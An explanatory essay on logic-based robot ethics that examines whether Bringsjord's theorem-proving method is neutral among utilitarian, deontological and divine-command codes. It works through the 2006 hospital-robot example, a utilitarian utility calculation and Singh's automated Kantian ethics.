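# Can a robot run on any ethical code? Interchangeable axiom sets in logic-based robot ethics

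## What does it mean for a robot to run on an ethical code written as axioms?

Logic-based robot ethics is an approach within machine ethics, the study of how to build machines whose conduct meets moral standards. Under this approach, a robot should perform an action only when software can prove, from moral principles written in a formal language, that the action is permissible. Selmer Bringsjord and his collaborators at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, have been developing one version since 2005. Human overseers choose the principles, someone rewrites them as formulas, and a theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs) checks each proposed action against them.

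The Rensselaer group also claims that the method is neutral among ethical theories, the general accounts of what makes actions right or wrong. An ethical code, in this setting, is the specific set of rules and principles that overseers choose for a particular robot, often based on such a theory. They can load a utilitarian code, which ranks actions by the happiness they produce, a deontological code, under which some acts are wrong whatever their results, or a divine-command code, under which right and wrong depend on what God commands. The proof machinery is supposed to work the same way in each case. We can call this claim "code-neutrality".

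### Axioms, proofs and "ought"

Suppose a town accepts the rule that anyone who borrows a library book ought to return it, and Ana has borrowed one. Anybody can see that Ana ought to return it, but a machine needs every part of that inference made explicit. The rule and the fact that Ana borrowed a book are axioms, the formulas from which reasoning starts. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by an accepted rule of inference. The accepted rules make up the proof calculus. The most familiar rule is modus ponens, which derives "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q".

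The word "ought" needs a symbol of its own, and deontic logic supplies one. The formula ○P means that it ought to be the case that P. The other two moral notions follow by standard definitions: P is forbidden when ○¬P holds (it ought to be that not-P), and P is permissible when ¬○¬P holds (there is no obligation to the contrary). With b for "Ana borrowed the book" and r for "Ana returns the book", the proof runs:

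1. b → ○r (the town's rule)
2. b (the fact)
3. ○r (from 1 and 2, by modus ponens)
4. ○r → ¬○¬r (an axiom of the deontic logic)
5. ¬○¬r (from 3 and 4, by modus ponens)

Line 5 means that returning the book is permissible, and the software must derive a formula of this kind before the robot may move. Lines 1 and 4 are both axioms, but a town could repeal only line 1, because line 4 belongs to the logic.

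The simplest common deontic logic goes by the name of standard deontic logic, or SDL. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, the main statement of the method, give it three axiom schemas, patterns in which P and Q stand for any formulas at all:

- **A1.** Every tautology is an axiom. (A tautology is a formula that is true whatever its parts mean, such as "P or not P".)
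- **A2.** ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q). If it ought to be that P implies Q, then if P ought to be, Q ought to be as well.
- **A3.** ○P → ¬○¬P. If P ought to be, then it is not the case that its opposite ought to be. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

SDL has two rules of inference. The first is modus ponens. The second lets us infer ○P from P, but only if we have already proved P (on the usual reading, from the logic alone, without assuming any facts). The second rule therefore doesn't imply that whatever happens ought to happen.

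These axioms can produce a contradiction when somebody fails in a duty. Bringsjord and colleagues show this with a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Jones ought to perform lifesaving surgery (○s). It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he is going to (○(s → t)). If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will (¬s → ○¬t). And Jones does not perform it (¬s). By A2 the second statement yields ○s → ○t, and the first then yields ○t. The third and fourth yield ○¬t. A3 rules out having both, so four plainly consistent statements produce a contradiction. Bringsjord and colleagues concede that robots will work alongside people who neglect their duties, and they name this as one of three threats to their programme. They point to other deontic logics that can handle such cases, which they were then trying to adapt and mechanise.

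SDL also cannot represent agents. The formula ○r means that the book ought to be returned but doesn't specify who must return it, so it is not much use for governing a robot. The paper's own demonstration therefore uses a logic from the philosopher John Horty, which has one operator for "agent α sees to it that P" and another for "α ought to see to it that P".

### The method of 2006

Human overseers first select an ethical code, C, for the robot. It might come from utilitarianism, Kant or divine-command theory, or be as short as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. It also needs rules specific to the robot's setting. A hospital code has to classify the relevant medical procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in each context, and a battlefield code has to protect non-combatants, perhaps with a few rare exceptions. Philosophers would normally write C in English.

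The designers then fix a logic L, with an exact grammar and proof calculus, and translate the code from English into a set of formulas in L. This set, Φ_C, is the axiom set in the narrow sense. The translation is harder than it sounds. Asimov's first law begins by requiring that a robot not harm a human being. Bringsjord and colleagues render that part roughly as follows: for every robot x, every human y and every state of affairs p, if p would injure y, then x ought to see to it that p does not obtain. They add that such a formula needs a more expressive logic than any they present in the paper.

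Moral formulas alone would not get a robot through a morning, so the designers add two further sets. Ω contains general truths about the concepts that the code takes for granted: time, events, actions, agents and, in a hospital, things like patients and medications. One such truth is that "later than" is transitive, so that if noon is later than ten and ten is later than eight, noon is later than eight. The authors describe the system of concepts behind Ω as "ethics-free". Φ_D contains the domain facts, the non-moral particulars of the workplace, such as the hospital's floor plan. The robot's software reasons from all three sets together:

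Φ_D ∪ Φ_C ∪ Ω ⊢ "action *a* is permissible"

The sign ∪ pools the sets, and ⊢ means that the formula on the right has a proof from the formulas on the left. The robot may perform *a* only if such a proof exists. It must also perform every relevant action that the code makes obligatory, subject to ties and conflicts among the actions open to it. The authors expected the pooled theory to hold at most about four million formulas, which they thought the provers of 2006 could already handle fast enough.

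When the software reaches no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour and the overseers take over. They can use an interactive system to query theorem provers and model finders. A model finder looks for a situation in which all the premises hold and the conclusion fails; if it finds one, no proof exists. Because people have to follow the reasoning, Bringsjord and colleagues insist on natural deduction, a style of proof close to the way mathematicians argue, rather than resolution, which many automated provers use but few people can read.

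Under this method, a robot doesn't perform an action without a proof that it is permissible, even if nothing in the code forbids it. People, by contrast, mostly treat whatever no rule forbids as allowed. A code of only prohibitions would leave a robot nearly motionless, since "do not steal" and "do not lie" don't entail that watering the plants is permissible. Whoever writes Φ_C has to include duties or permissions too, which is presumably why a hospital code is meant to classify procedures one by one.

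Officially, swapping codes replaces only Φ_C. For a household robot in Ana's place, the rule b → ○r belongs to Φ_C and the fact b to Φ_D. If the overseers load a code whose only principle is that one ought to do whatever produces the most happiness, line 1 of the proof disappears and the rest no longer follows, while the prover, the calculus and the truths about time stay the same. But the new code cannot yield a verdict until somebody adds facts about who gains and who loses when the book goes back, which the old code did not require in Φ_D. A divine-command code would need a vocabulary for commands and for the one who gives them. The paper's definition of the ontology as the non-moral concepts that C presupposes partly reflects this dependence. "Ethics-free" can reasonably mean that the formulas make no moral claims, but not that the same formulas will serve every code.

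The 2006 paper is also imprecise about whether changing the ethical code means changing the logic. It summarises its proposal as a demand for proofs of permissibility in a deontic logic that humans select, and it defines a deontic logic as one that formalises an ethical code. On that wording, the overseers choose a logic, and changing the ethical code might also change L. The paper seems to accept this, reporting that each logic implemented makes the next one easier because similar logics can share much of their program code. But reusing software between logics is a weaker kind of interchangeability than running every ethical code on the same proof machinery, which full code-neutrality requires.

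The method also lets overseers combine theories. In the paper's example, a hospital might regulate doses of painkillers on utilitarian lines and mercy killing on deontological ones. This works as long as the two parts never conflict over a single case. If they do, the combined theory contains a contradiction, and classical logic, which SDL includes in full through A1, allows a proof of anything from a contradiction. Every action would then be provably permissible. The risk is real, because Bringsjord and his Rensselaer colleague Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu later conceded, in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (2023), written with Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, that the main ethical theories are, as far as they can tell after much work on formalising them, pairwise inconsistent. They also admitted that they had no solution ready to recommend.

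### How the claim of neutrality developed

The programme first appeared in public at a symposium on machine ethics that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held in autumn 2005. The contents list from AAAI (2005) includes the Rensselaer group's paper on mechanised deontic logic, as well as a paper on a "Utilibot" (a mobile robot based on utilitarianism), one titled "Deontological Machine Ethics", and one on implementing two particular ethical theories. The Rensselaer group offered a framework into which other people could put their own ethical theories. Judging by the titles, several of the other contributors had instead picked a theory and set out to build it.

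By May 2006 the idea had become a general method. That month, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello gave the plainest early statement of neutrality in a paper: "We express no preferences over ethical theories". They noted that readers and ethicists do have such preferences, and aimed to supply technology that supports them. To show how this might work, they ran two imaginary hospital robots under four different codes. *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (Bringsjord 2006), a set of lecture slides, divides the method into four "solution steps": human overseers select a theory, principles and rules; somebody formalises the selection in a deontic logic; somebody mechanises the logic; and from then on every action must be provably permissible.

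The group then moved to a much richer logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) describes it as a quantified modal logic, which can generalise over objects with "all" and "some" and has operators for notions such as belief and obligation. Its core is the event calculus, a formal theory of how events change the world over time. Bringsjord and Giancola's lecture slides, *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (2019), give its grammar and rules. In SDL the symbol ○ attaches to a bare proposition, whereas DCEC's obligation operator takes an agent, a time, a condition and an action. Other operators cover perceiving, knowing, believing, desiring, intending and communicating. One rule of inference connects obligation to intention. If an agent believes that a condition holds, believes that it ought to act under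 that condition, and does have that obligation, then it knows that it intends to act. This rule is part of the calculus rather than of any ethical code, so it applies whichever code the overseers load.

The group used DCEC to model a series of moral ideas. The 2017 paper automated the doctrine of double effect, under which a harmful side effect can be permissible if the agent neither intends it nor uses it as the means to the good effect, and if the good outweighs the harm. In *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) turned to virtue ethics, theories that start from good character, and called their attempt embryonic. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) listed double effect, virtue ethics and *akrasia* (acting against one's own moral judgement) among the ideas researchers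 had modelled in DCEC.

The procedure came to be called the Four Steps, which the group traces to "Ethical Operating Systems", a 2018 book chapter by Govindarajulu and others. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) summarise the steps in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*. The first is to select one or more ethical theories from families such as utilitarianism, virtue ethics and divine command. The second is to automate the search for proofs, the third is to build the ethical checks into the robot's operating system, and the fourth is to put the whole system into a physical machine. They write that the framework "can be applied to any ethical theory", or to any collection or family of theories, but only if the theory can be formalised in terms of notions such as obligatory, permissible and forbidden.

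This claim goes well beyond the sentence of 2006, which only expressed a lack of preference among theories. Holding that a framework applies to *any* theory is a claim about what a formal language can capture, and one respectable theory that can't be formalized this way would refute it. The evidence in 2021 was that the group had, "for the most part" and at one time or another, done some work based on each of the well-known families. That is a fair start, but it is far from a finished axiom set for every theory in each family.

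The wording has since become more careful. In the 2023 paper with Nallur and colleagues, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu split step one in two, so that overseers first pick a theory and then a particular code under it, such as the Nuremberg Code or the US laws of war. They also now claim only that the framework covers "any credible ethical theory or code". They count a theory as credible only if its content is expressed as declarative statements. A footnote mentions that Bringsjord prefers divine-command ethics, but this doesn't undermine the claim, which is about what the framework can run.

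It is still unclear whether the machinery is neutral. That depends on whether a logic with A3 or something like it among its axioms, and with rules that tie obligation to intention, can treat utilitarian, Kantian and divine-command codes alike. It is also unclear how much neutrality would settle. Even if a prover worked equally well with every code, a hospital's overseers would still need to know which code is correct to choose one, and somebody would still have to decide who the overseers are.

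## What happens when one code is swapped for another?

In their 2006 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues worked through one swap of codes, using an example small enough to check by hand. It is set in an intensive care unit in 2020, where two robots work the night shift. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but should come off it gradually as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after patient H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain that only a very costly drug can control.

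Each robot can take one questionable action. R1 can perform "term", which ends H1's life support without human authorization so that her organs can go to five people who will otherwise die soon. R2 can perform "delay", which holds back H2's painkiller to save money for a hospital that is short of funds.

### Four codes, four outcomes, four queries

The example uses the two operators of Horty's logic. We can write ⊙₁P for "R1 ought to see to it that P" and Δ₁P for "R1 sees to it that P", with a subscript 2 for R2. The four candidate codes are then:

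| Code | Formula | In English |
|---|---|---|
| J | J → ⊙₁ term | If J is in force, R1 ought to end H1's life support. |
| J* | (J* → J) ∧ (J* → ⊙₂ delay) | If J* is in force, so is J, and R2 ought to delay H2's drug. |
| O | O → ⊙₂ ¬delay | If O is in force, R2 ought to see to it that H2's drug is not late. |
| O* | (O* → O) ∧ (O* → ⊙₁ ¬term) | If O* is in force, so is O, and R1 ought to keep H1's life support on. |

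Bringsjord and colleagues describe J as a very harsh utilitarian code and O as closer to current common sense. J* extends the harshness to the second robot, and O* extends the benevolence to the first. (Their own English version of J* gives the second duty to R1. This must be a slip, since the formula gives it to R2.)

Each combination of actions then gets a plus sign if its outcome is good or a minus sign if it is bad. Exclamation marks make either sign stronger.

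| R1 | R2 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| keeps life support on | delivers the drug | (+!!) |
| keeps life support on | delays the drug | (-) |
| ends life support | delivers the drug | (-!) |
| ends life support | delays the drug | (-!!) |

Each row is one more axiom. The first, for instance, is (Δ₁ ¬term ∧ Δ₂ ¬delay) → (+!!).

The four queries all have the same form: suppose that a given code is in force, and ask whether (+!!) follows. For J, O and J* the answer is no. For O* it is yes, and the proof runs:

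1. O* (the supposition)
2. O (from 1, because O* → O)
3. ⊙₂ ¬delay (from 2, by code O)
4. ⊙₁ ¬term (from 1, by the second half of O*)
5. Δ₂ ¬delay (from 3, if R2 does what it ought to do)
6. Δ₁ ¬term (from 4, if R1 does what it ought to do)
7. (+!!) (from 5 and 6, by the first outcome axiom)

J* fails because it requires both harmful actions, so the same reasoning leads to (-!!). J requires only the first, but it also fails because H1 loses her life support whatever R2 does. O fails because it places no requirement on R1. The best outcome is compatible with O, but so is a case in which R2 delivers the drug and R1 disconnects H1, so (+!!) cannot be proved from O.

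These queries test only what the duties in a code would bring about. They leave out the method's rule that a robot needs a proof of permissibility before it acts. Nothing in O proves that ending H1's life support is permissible, so a robot that followed the rule would leave the machine running under O too.

A "no" means only that (+!!) has no proof, not that the best outcome is impossible. Proving from J* that (+!!) is false would require an axiom stating that no night can earn two marks, and there isn't one.

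### From duty to deed

Lines 5 and 6 of the proof pass from what the robots ought to do to what they actually do. No code contains anything that allows this step, so Bringsjord and colleagues add a premise. They assume that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations:

⊙₁⊙₁P → Δ₁P, and likewise for R2.

An obligation is stringent when the agent ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P. For example, you may simply be obliged to arrive at a meeting on time, but your obligation is more demanding if you are obliged to see to it that you are obliged to arrive on time.

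As written, the premise doesn't fit the codes, because it needs two ⊙ operators and O* yields ⊙₁ ¬term, which has only one. The paper deals with this by assumption, describing the proofs as easy "assuming that obligations are stringent". It leaves proving stringency to people working with an interactive reasoning system. It also notes that the formula has the same form as a well-known theorem of modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity), that anything possibly necessary is necessary.

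In fact, ⊙₁⊙₁ ¬term follows from ⊙₁ ¬term in the logic itself. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, give a simplified semantics for Horty's logic (STIT is short for "seeing to it that"). They model a moment of choice as a set of worlds, one for each way things could turn out, and mark some of these worlds as best for each agent. "R1 ought to see to it that P" is true when P holds in every world that is best for R1. The best worlds are the same from every world in the set, so the sentence is true in all the worlds or in none. If ⊙₁ ¬term is true in any world, it is therefore true in R1's best worlds, which is what ⊙₁⊙₁ ¬term requires. The converse also holds, because every agent has at least one best world.

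So every plain obligation is already stringent, and the proof succeeds. But this removes the distinction between plain and stringent obligations that the meeting was supposed to illustrate. The premise now amounts to assuming that the robots do everything they ought to do.

The assumption that agents always do their duty can't be a theorem of the logic. In Lyon and van Berkel's example, Jade, a cyclist in Britain, ought to keep left and is able to, but chooses not to. Their logic represents her without contradiction, so it can't contain a proof that agents always do their duty. The modal theorem that Bringsjord and colleagues mention has a counterpart in this logic, ⊙₁⊙₁P implies ⊙₁P, but its conclusion is still an obligation, so someone has to add the step from obligation to action as a separate assumption.

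The 2005 implementation included the stringency premise as a coded assumption. The logician Yuko Murakami, who had axiomatised Horty's logic, summarised the robot example in a workshop paper, *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (2007), which lists the premise as a "key assumption also coded", next to the marks for the outcomes. Readers who follow the 2006 paper's recipe for reproducing the result with an ordinary theorem prover have to do slightly more, because the recipe turns ⊙ into a function symbol and the prover can use only the properties of that symbol that they supply. They would have to add the step from ⊙P to ⊙⊙P, or simply replace the premise with ⊙P → ΔP.

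The example therefore assumes that robots carry out their obligations, which the wider method is meant to achieve. This does no harm if we treat the queries as tests of the codes rather than the robots.

Another option is to drop the premise and accept a weaker conclusion. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, rebuilt the example in standard deontic logic, where ○P is true when P holds in every ideal world, meaning every world in which all the obligations are met. They stipulated that the marks apply in the ideal worlds as well as the actual one. They then used the theorem prover Hyper to look for a case in which O* is in force but some ideal world lacks (+!!). No such case exists, and the same kind of test showed that J, J* and O don't guarantee (+!!). A shorter version, *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015),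 reports that the check on O* took about 2.6 seconds. The result proves that under O* the best outcome *ought* to come about, but whether it does still depends on the robots.

The rerun by Furbach and colleagues is also useful because they had a search procedure for their simpler logic that always finishes. According to Lyon and van Berkel, the 2005 team encoded proof rules for Horty's logic in Athena, an interactive proof system. They could then verify a proof by machine, but they specified no search procedure that is sure to stop. A search that may never end can confirm a "yes" but cannot establish a "no", and three of the four answers are "no". In an example this small we can find the counterexamples ourselves, as with O above, but for a hospital's full code we would need a procedure that always finishes.

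### What the swap replaced

Very little changes when the overseers move from J* to O*. All four conditionals stay among the axioms, and the person running the queries supposes a different letter each time. The rules of proof, the outcome axioms and the assumption that robots comply also stay fixed. This shows a modest kind of code-neutrality, since the same rules handle an order to kill a patient and an order to keep her alive. The result is unsurprising, because modus ponens derives "R1 ought to do it" from "if J, then R1 ought to do it" and J, whatever the action is.

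The example was supposed to involve different ethical theories, but they are hard to find in the formulas. J is meant to be utilitarian, but its formula contains nothing about happiness, harm or numbers of people. The story's five people waiting for organs do not appear in any of the axioms.

If the hospital discovered that H1's organs matched none of the five, a utilitarian who had favoured ending her life support would change their mind, because killing her would save nobody. We can add the mismatch to the robot's domain facts, but J still yields ⊙₁ term by the same proof, because that proof never depended on the organs being usable.

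An axiom set that contained the theory might include the principle that R1 ought to choose whichever available action leaves the most people alive, along with the facts that "term" saves five people and kills one. The prover would then have to derive ⊙₁ term, and the derivation would fail if the facts about the organs changed. In J, the conclusion of this argument is instead an axiom.

O* has the same problem in reverse, because nothing in it is distinctively non-utilitarian. Act utilitarianism judges each action by its consequences, while rule utilitarianism judges general rules by theirs. According to a footnote in the 2006 paper, philosophers introduced rule utilitarianism as an antidote to naive act utilitarianism, some versions of which seem to require killing one person to save many. A rule utilitarian could therefore accept O* as it stands, and so could a Kantian or someone who believes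 that God forbids killing the sick. If the overseers switched from one of these theories to another, they might not have to change the code at all.

So the demonstration swaps verdicts, or directives, but doesn't test whether theories can be swapped. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, suspect that the approach couldn't pass such a test, because they hold that formalisations based on deontic logic suit ethical systems built from laws, with clear permissions and prohibitions, but not systems that judge actions by their consequences. The hospital example can't settle this, since nobody tried to write the consequences into the code. J happens to agree with some utilitarians, but it is easy to formalise because it has the form of a law.

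Bringsjord and colleagues deliberately simplified their example for a broad readership, leaving out the full classification of procedures that a real hospital code needs. Including it would give R1 verdicts for more situations, but still none of the utilitarian's reasons for them.

### Reversing the ranking

The queries ask about the *best* outcome, but none of the four codes specifies which outcome is best, so the ranking is a separate input. Bringsjord and colleagues introduce the outcomes as seen "from the standpoint of each ethical agent", meaning the two robots, but they give both robots the same marks under every code. They used symbols instead of numbers to avoid suggesting that anyone was measuring utility. The symbols leave the method of measurement open, but they still fix the order of the outcomes, an order that a supporter of J* would reject.

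The prover does not treat the marks as ordered. Furbach and colleagues point out that terms like (+!!) are "just propositional atomic formulae", so they could equally well be written *q* or *r*. The ranking affects the result only because people know what the marks stand for and choose to ask about (+!!). We can therefore reassign the marks and run the queries again.

An overseer might care first about the number of survivors and second about the hospital's budget. If R1 ends life support and R2 delays the drug, five people live and the hospital saves money, so this outcome is rated (+!!). Ending life support and delivering the drug saves the five at some expense and is rated (-). Keeping H1 on life support and delaying the drug saves money but lets the five die, and is rated (-!). Keeping her on life support and delivering the drug is now the worst outcome, rated (-!!). The codes, the logic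 and the compliance premise do not change.

| Code supposed | (+!!) provable under the 2006 ranking? | (+!!) provable under the reversed ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| J | no | no |
| O | no | no |
| J* | no | yes |
| O* | yes | no |

The new proof mirrors the old one and also takes seven lines. J* yields J, which yields ⊙₁ term, and J* also yields ⊙₂ delay. The compliance premise implies that the robots carry out both duties, and the new outcome axiom then yields (+!!). J now fails because it doesn't cover R2, just as O failed before because it didn't cover R1. O* leads to the outcome with the worst mark.

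Which code, if any, proves the top-ranked outcome depends on how the outcomes are ranked. If ending life support and delivering the drug were ranked first instead, no single code would prove that outcome, but J and O together would, because they give compatible orders to different robots. If keeping life support on and delaying the drug were ranked first, no single code or consistent combination of the four would prove it.

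The paper presents the queries as a way of selecting a code. It states that "our technique will ensure that C is set to O*", because only O* secures the best outcome. Other researchers read it the same way. Murakami describes the system as picking a code that produces a desirable outcome, and Dyoub and colleagues describe Athena as querying each candidate to decide which should be operative. If the method works this way, the person who writes the ranking has in effect chosen the code, through a moral judgement that the method treats as just another input.

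### Whose preferences are these?

The paper expresses no preferences over ethical theories, but its authors' own moral views are easy to find in it. They describe both "term" and "delay" as unsavoury before any code is in place. They write that "we certainly don't want" robots to disconnect patients so that others can have their organs, even if some other code makes it obligatory. They call the outcome marked (+!!) "obviously" the desired one and hope that the overseers will have insisted on O*. They also expect any candidate theory to treat harm to humans as unacceptable except in extreme cases.

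These preferences concern particular actions, and a person can condemn killing H1 without having settled on a theory. But according to the paper, some strands of act utilitarianism approve of killing one patient to provide organs for several others. Ruling out the killing whatever the code requires therefore rules out those strands too.

A better defence separates the engine from the people who use it. The overseers choose a code and, before letting it govern a ward, check whether following it would lead to results they can accept. The ranking records which results those are. Programmers similarly write tests for new software, and those tests express what the programmers want without making the programming language biased. On this reading, the paper's asides are the remarks of people imagining themselves as overseers, and a neutral engine should produce J*'s victory when the ranking is reversed.

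Parts of the text support this reading. The method begins with people selecting a code, and Bringsjord's lecture slides reduce the hospital example to the statement that C proves (+!!), where C is O*. The remark about overseers having required O* also suggests that they chose it before anyone ran a query. The sentence that says the technique ensures C is set to O* fits less well. To make it fit, we would have to add "given a ranking that the overseers have already accepted".

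I think even a deontologist who objects to consequentialist tests could judge a code by its outcomes in this example, because each "outcome" is only a pair of actions by the two robots. The deontologist could give the top mark to the pair in which neither robot wrongs its patient, without considering what happens afterwards.

The test is not very demanding here. The mark (+!!) belongs to the combination of keeping life support on and delivering the drug, and O* commands those two actions, so the "yes" only confirms that the code requires what the overseers had already decided was best. The check would be more useful with a large code. Furbach and colleagues note that real systems of norms can be too big for anyone to see whether they are even consistent. A prover might find that two sensible-looking rules on different pages jointly require a robot to withhold a painkiller, which would tell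 the overseers something new, provided they had marked that result as bad.

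## How are utilitarian, deontological and divine-command theories turned into axioms?

Code J in the hospital example contained a utilitarian's verdict but not the theory behind it. A short general formula can state the main principle of each of the three families of theory, but someone must also supply a second, usually much longer input before a prover can derive a verdict.

### Act utilitarianism: a rule and a table of utilities

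*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* defines act utilitarianism as the view that an action is obligatory if and only if it produces the most utility among all competing actions. The paper never writes this definition as an axiom, but it has the tools to do so. DCEC uses "fluents" to represent facts that can start and stop holding, such as "the lift works". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add a utility function μ, which gives each fluent a number at each moment, positive if the fact is good and negative if it is bad.

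To find the utility of an action α at time t, we choose a time horizon H. For every moment y after t and up to H, we add the utilities of the facts that the action starts and subtract the utilities of the facts that it ends:

U(α) = Σ (from y = t+1 to H) [ Σ μ(f, y) over each f that α starts − Σ μ(f, y) over each f that α ends ]

Ending a bad fact counts as a gain, because subtracting a negative number adds to the total. With U defined, two axioms express the theory for an agent *a* in a situation σ:

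- O(a, t, σ, happens(action(a, α), t)) ↔ U(α) > U(β) for every other option β
- O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) ↔ U(β) > U(α) for some option β

The first axiom makes the single best option obligatory, and the second forbids any option that is worse than another. If two options tie for best, neither is obligatory and both are permissible. If the first axiom used ≥, both would be obligatory, and a robot that could do only one would violate a duty whatever it did.

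Suppose a robot staffs the front desk of a block of flats on a winter afternoon. It can stay there, repair the lift, or go outside and keep the path clear of snow. Either job takes it away from the desk for the remaining three hours of its shift. Somebody has filled in the utilities:

| Fact | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lift works | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| There is drilling noise | -2 | 0 | 0 |
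| The path is clear | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Someone is at the desk | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Repairing the lift starts the first two facts and ends the fourth. Clearing the path starts the third and also ends the fourth. Staying at the desk starts and ends nothing, so its utility is zero.

| Option | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the lift | 0 - 2 - 1 = -3 | 5 + 0 - 1 = 4 | 5 + 0 - 1 = 4 | 5 |
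| Clear the path | 2 - 1 = 1 | 2 - 1 = 1 | 2 - 1 = 1 | 3 |
| Stay at the desk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot ought to repair the lift. If it learns that the building has no spare part, so that drilling would not make the lift work, the utility of repairing falls to -5 and the robot ought to clear the path instead. Unlike code J, this code changes the robot's obligation when the relevant facts change.

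The verdict also depends on choices unrelated to the building, such as the horizon. If it is two hours instead of three, repairing the lift scores 1 and clearing the path scores 2, so the robot ought to clear the path. The formula doesn't check that a fact still holds at the later moments it counts. The values in the table have to account for that, which is why the noise has zeros after the first hour.

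A utilitarian robot also needs a weight for each person's well-being, as Gips (1991) observed in *Towards the Ethical Robot*. Suppose the noise bothers only one tenant, a nurse who sleeps during the day, and the overseers decide to triple the weight of her well-being. The noise then subtracts 6 instead of 2, so repairing the lift scores only 1 and the robot clears the path instead. Classical utilitarians give everyone the same weight, but the two axioms don't require this. Because μ assigns numbers to facts and not to people, the table could contain unequal weights without anybody noticing.

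The prover also needs an axiom stating that the three options are the only ones. Without it, the prover cannot show that repairing the lift is better than every alternative. It needs a complete list of effects too. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, considers this the main obstacle to automating consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Assessing even one result requires knowledge of the world before and after the action, and the work grows with the number of people affected. Counting only short-term effects reduces the work, but it leaves out later effects that also matter under the theory.

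Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume that a utility function already exists. In a footnote, they say that the obvious way to get one is to learn it, but that there are good arguments that this can be very hard.

### Deontology: a list of rules, or a test that produces them

The simplest deontological code is a list of prohibitions. A ban on lying becomes the formula O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, lie), t)) for every agent, time and situation, and a ban on theft has its own formula. Such a code needs no utilities and only the few facts the robot needs to recognise a lie or a theft. But the list covers only the acts its writers thought of, and it includes no reasons for prohibiting them.

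Kant's Formula of Universal Law offers a way to generate the rules. It requires us to act only on a maxim that we can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle an agent takes herself to be acting on. A machine that could apply the formula would take a maxim as input and output a rule about it.

In 2006 the philosopher Thomas Powers examined the prospects for such a "Kantian machine". According to Singh's summary, Powers considered Kantian ethics an attractive candidate because it emphasises formal rules, which computers generally handle well. But Powers also thought the machine would need a non-monotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. Its builders would have to define Kant's principle exactly and decide which circumstances belong in a maxim.

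Singh tried to remove the first two obstacles. For the logic, Singh uses the dyadic deontic logic of José Carmo and Andrew Jones, in which O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B, so an obligation can lapse when the context changes. For the definition, Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. On an older reading, Kant's test forbids a maxim if its universal adoption would make the action impossible. This rules out false promises, because nobody would accept promises if everyone broke them. But it cannot rule out a mother's maxim of killing her crying children to get some sleep, because killing would still be possible if everyone did it. On Korsgaard's reading, the test forbids a maxim if its universal adoption would defeat the agent's own purpose. This rules out the mother's maxim, because a mother who wants to sleep also wants to be alive, and her own mother might have killed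 her if all mothers killed noisy children.

The formal version has five parts:

1. A maxim is a triple (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G.
2. An agent *wills* a maxim if, in every possible world where C holds, she does A.
3. A maxim is *effective* for an agent if G comes about exactly when she wills the maxim.
4. A maxim is *not universalizable* if, supposing that everyone wills it, it is not effective.
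5. If a well-formed maxim is not universalizable, it is prohibited.

We can test the maxim "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get easy money". If everyone wills it, lenders notice and stop lending, so the agent makes her false promise and gets no money. Because she wills the maxim but its goal does not come about, the maxim is not effective. It is therefore not universalizable, and part 5 prohibits it. The step about lenders relies on a fact about human behaviour. Both Kant's test and utilitarianism need such facts, although Singh argues that Kant's test needs far fewer.

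Singh wrote the definitions in Isabelle, a program for building and checking formal proofs, adding about 100 lines to an existing implementation of the dyadic logic. A companion program, Nitpick, searched for small models and found one in which the base logic holds and part 5 fails, so part 5 doesn't follow from the base logic. It found another in which both hold, so the two are consistent. Isabelle then produced proofs that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible, given definitions on which a lie aims to make somebody believe a falsehood and a joke does not. It also proved that you may lie to a murderer who comes to your door looking for his victim. Korsgaard argues that such a murderer hides his purpose, so the maxim is really one of lying to a liar.

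The printed definition of "well-formed" has a fault that undermines these proofs. It is meant to exclude useless maxims, such as eating breakfast when one eats breakfast in order to eat breakfast, by requiring ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A) in every world. In classical logic, however, C → G is false only when C is true and G is false. So for any maxim that passes, the circumstances hold in every world, but the agent never performs the act and the goal never comes about. An agent who never performs the act does not will the maxim, so the supposition in part 4, that everyone wills it, is false. A conditional with a false antecedent is true, so every well-formed maxim counts as not universalizable, and part 5 prohibits it, whether it concerns lying or watering the plants.

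The published proof about lying fits this diagnosis. Two of its premises are that the maxim is a lie and that nobody believes a falsehood that everyone utters, but its steps cite neither. The proof shows that the maxim is not universalizable using only the premise that it is well-formed. The premises about joking include the same assumption, so part 5 prohibits joking too. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", Isabelle could prove joking permissible only because the premises contradict one another, and anything follows from a contradiction.

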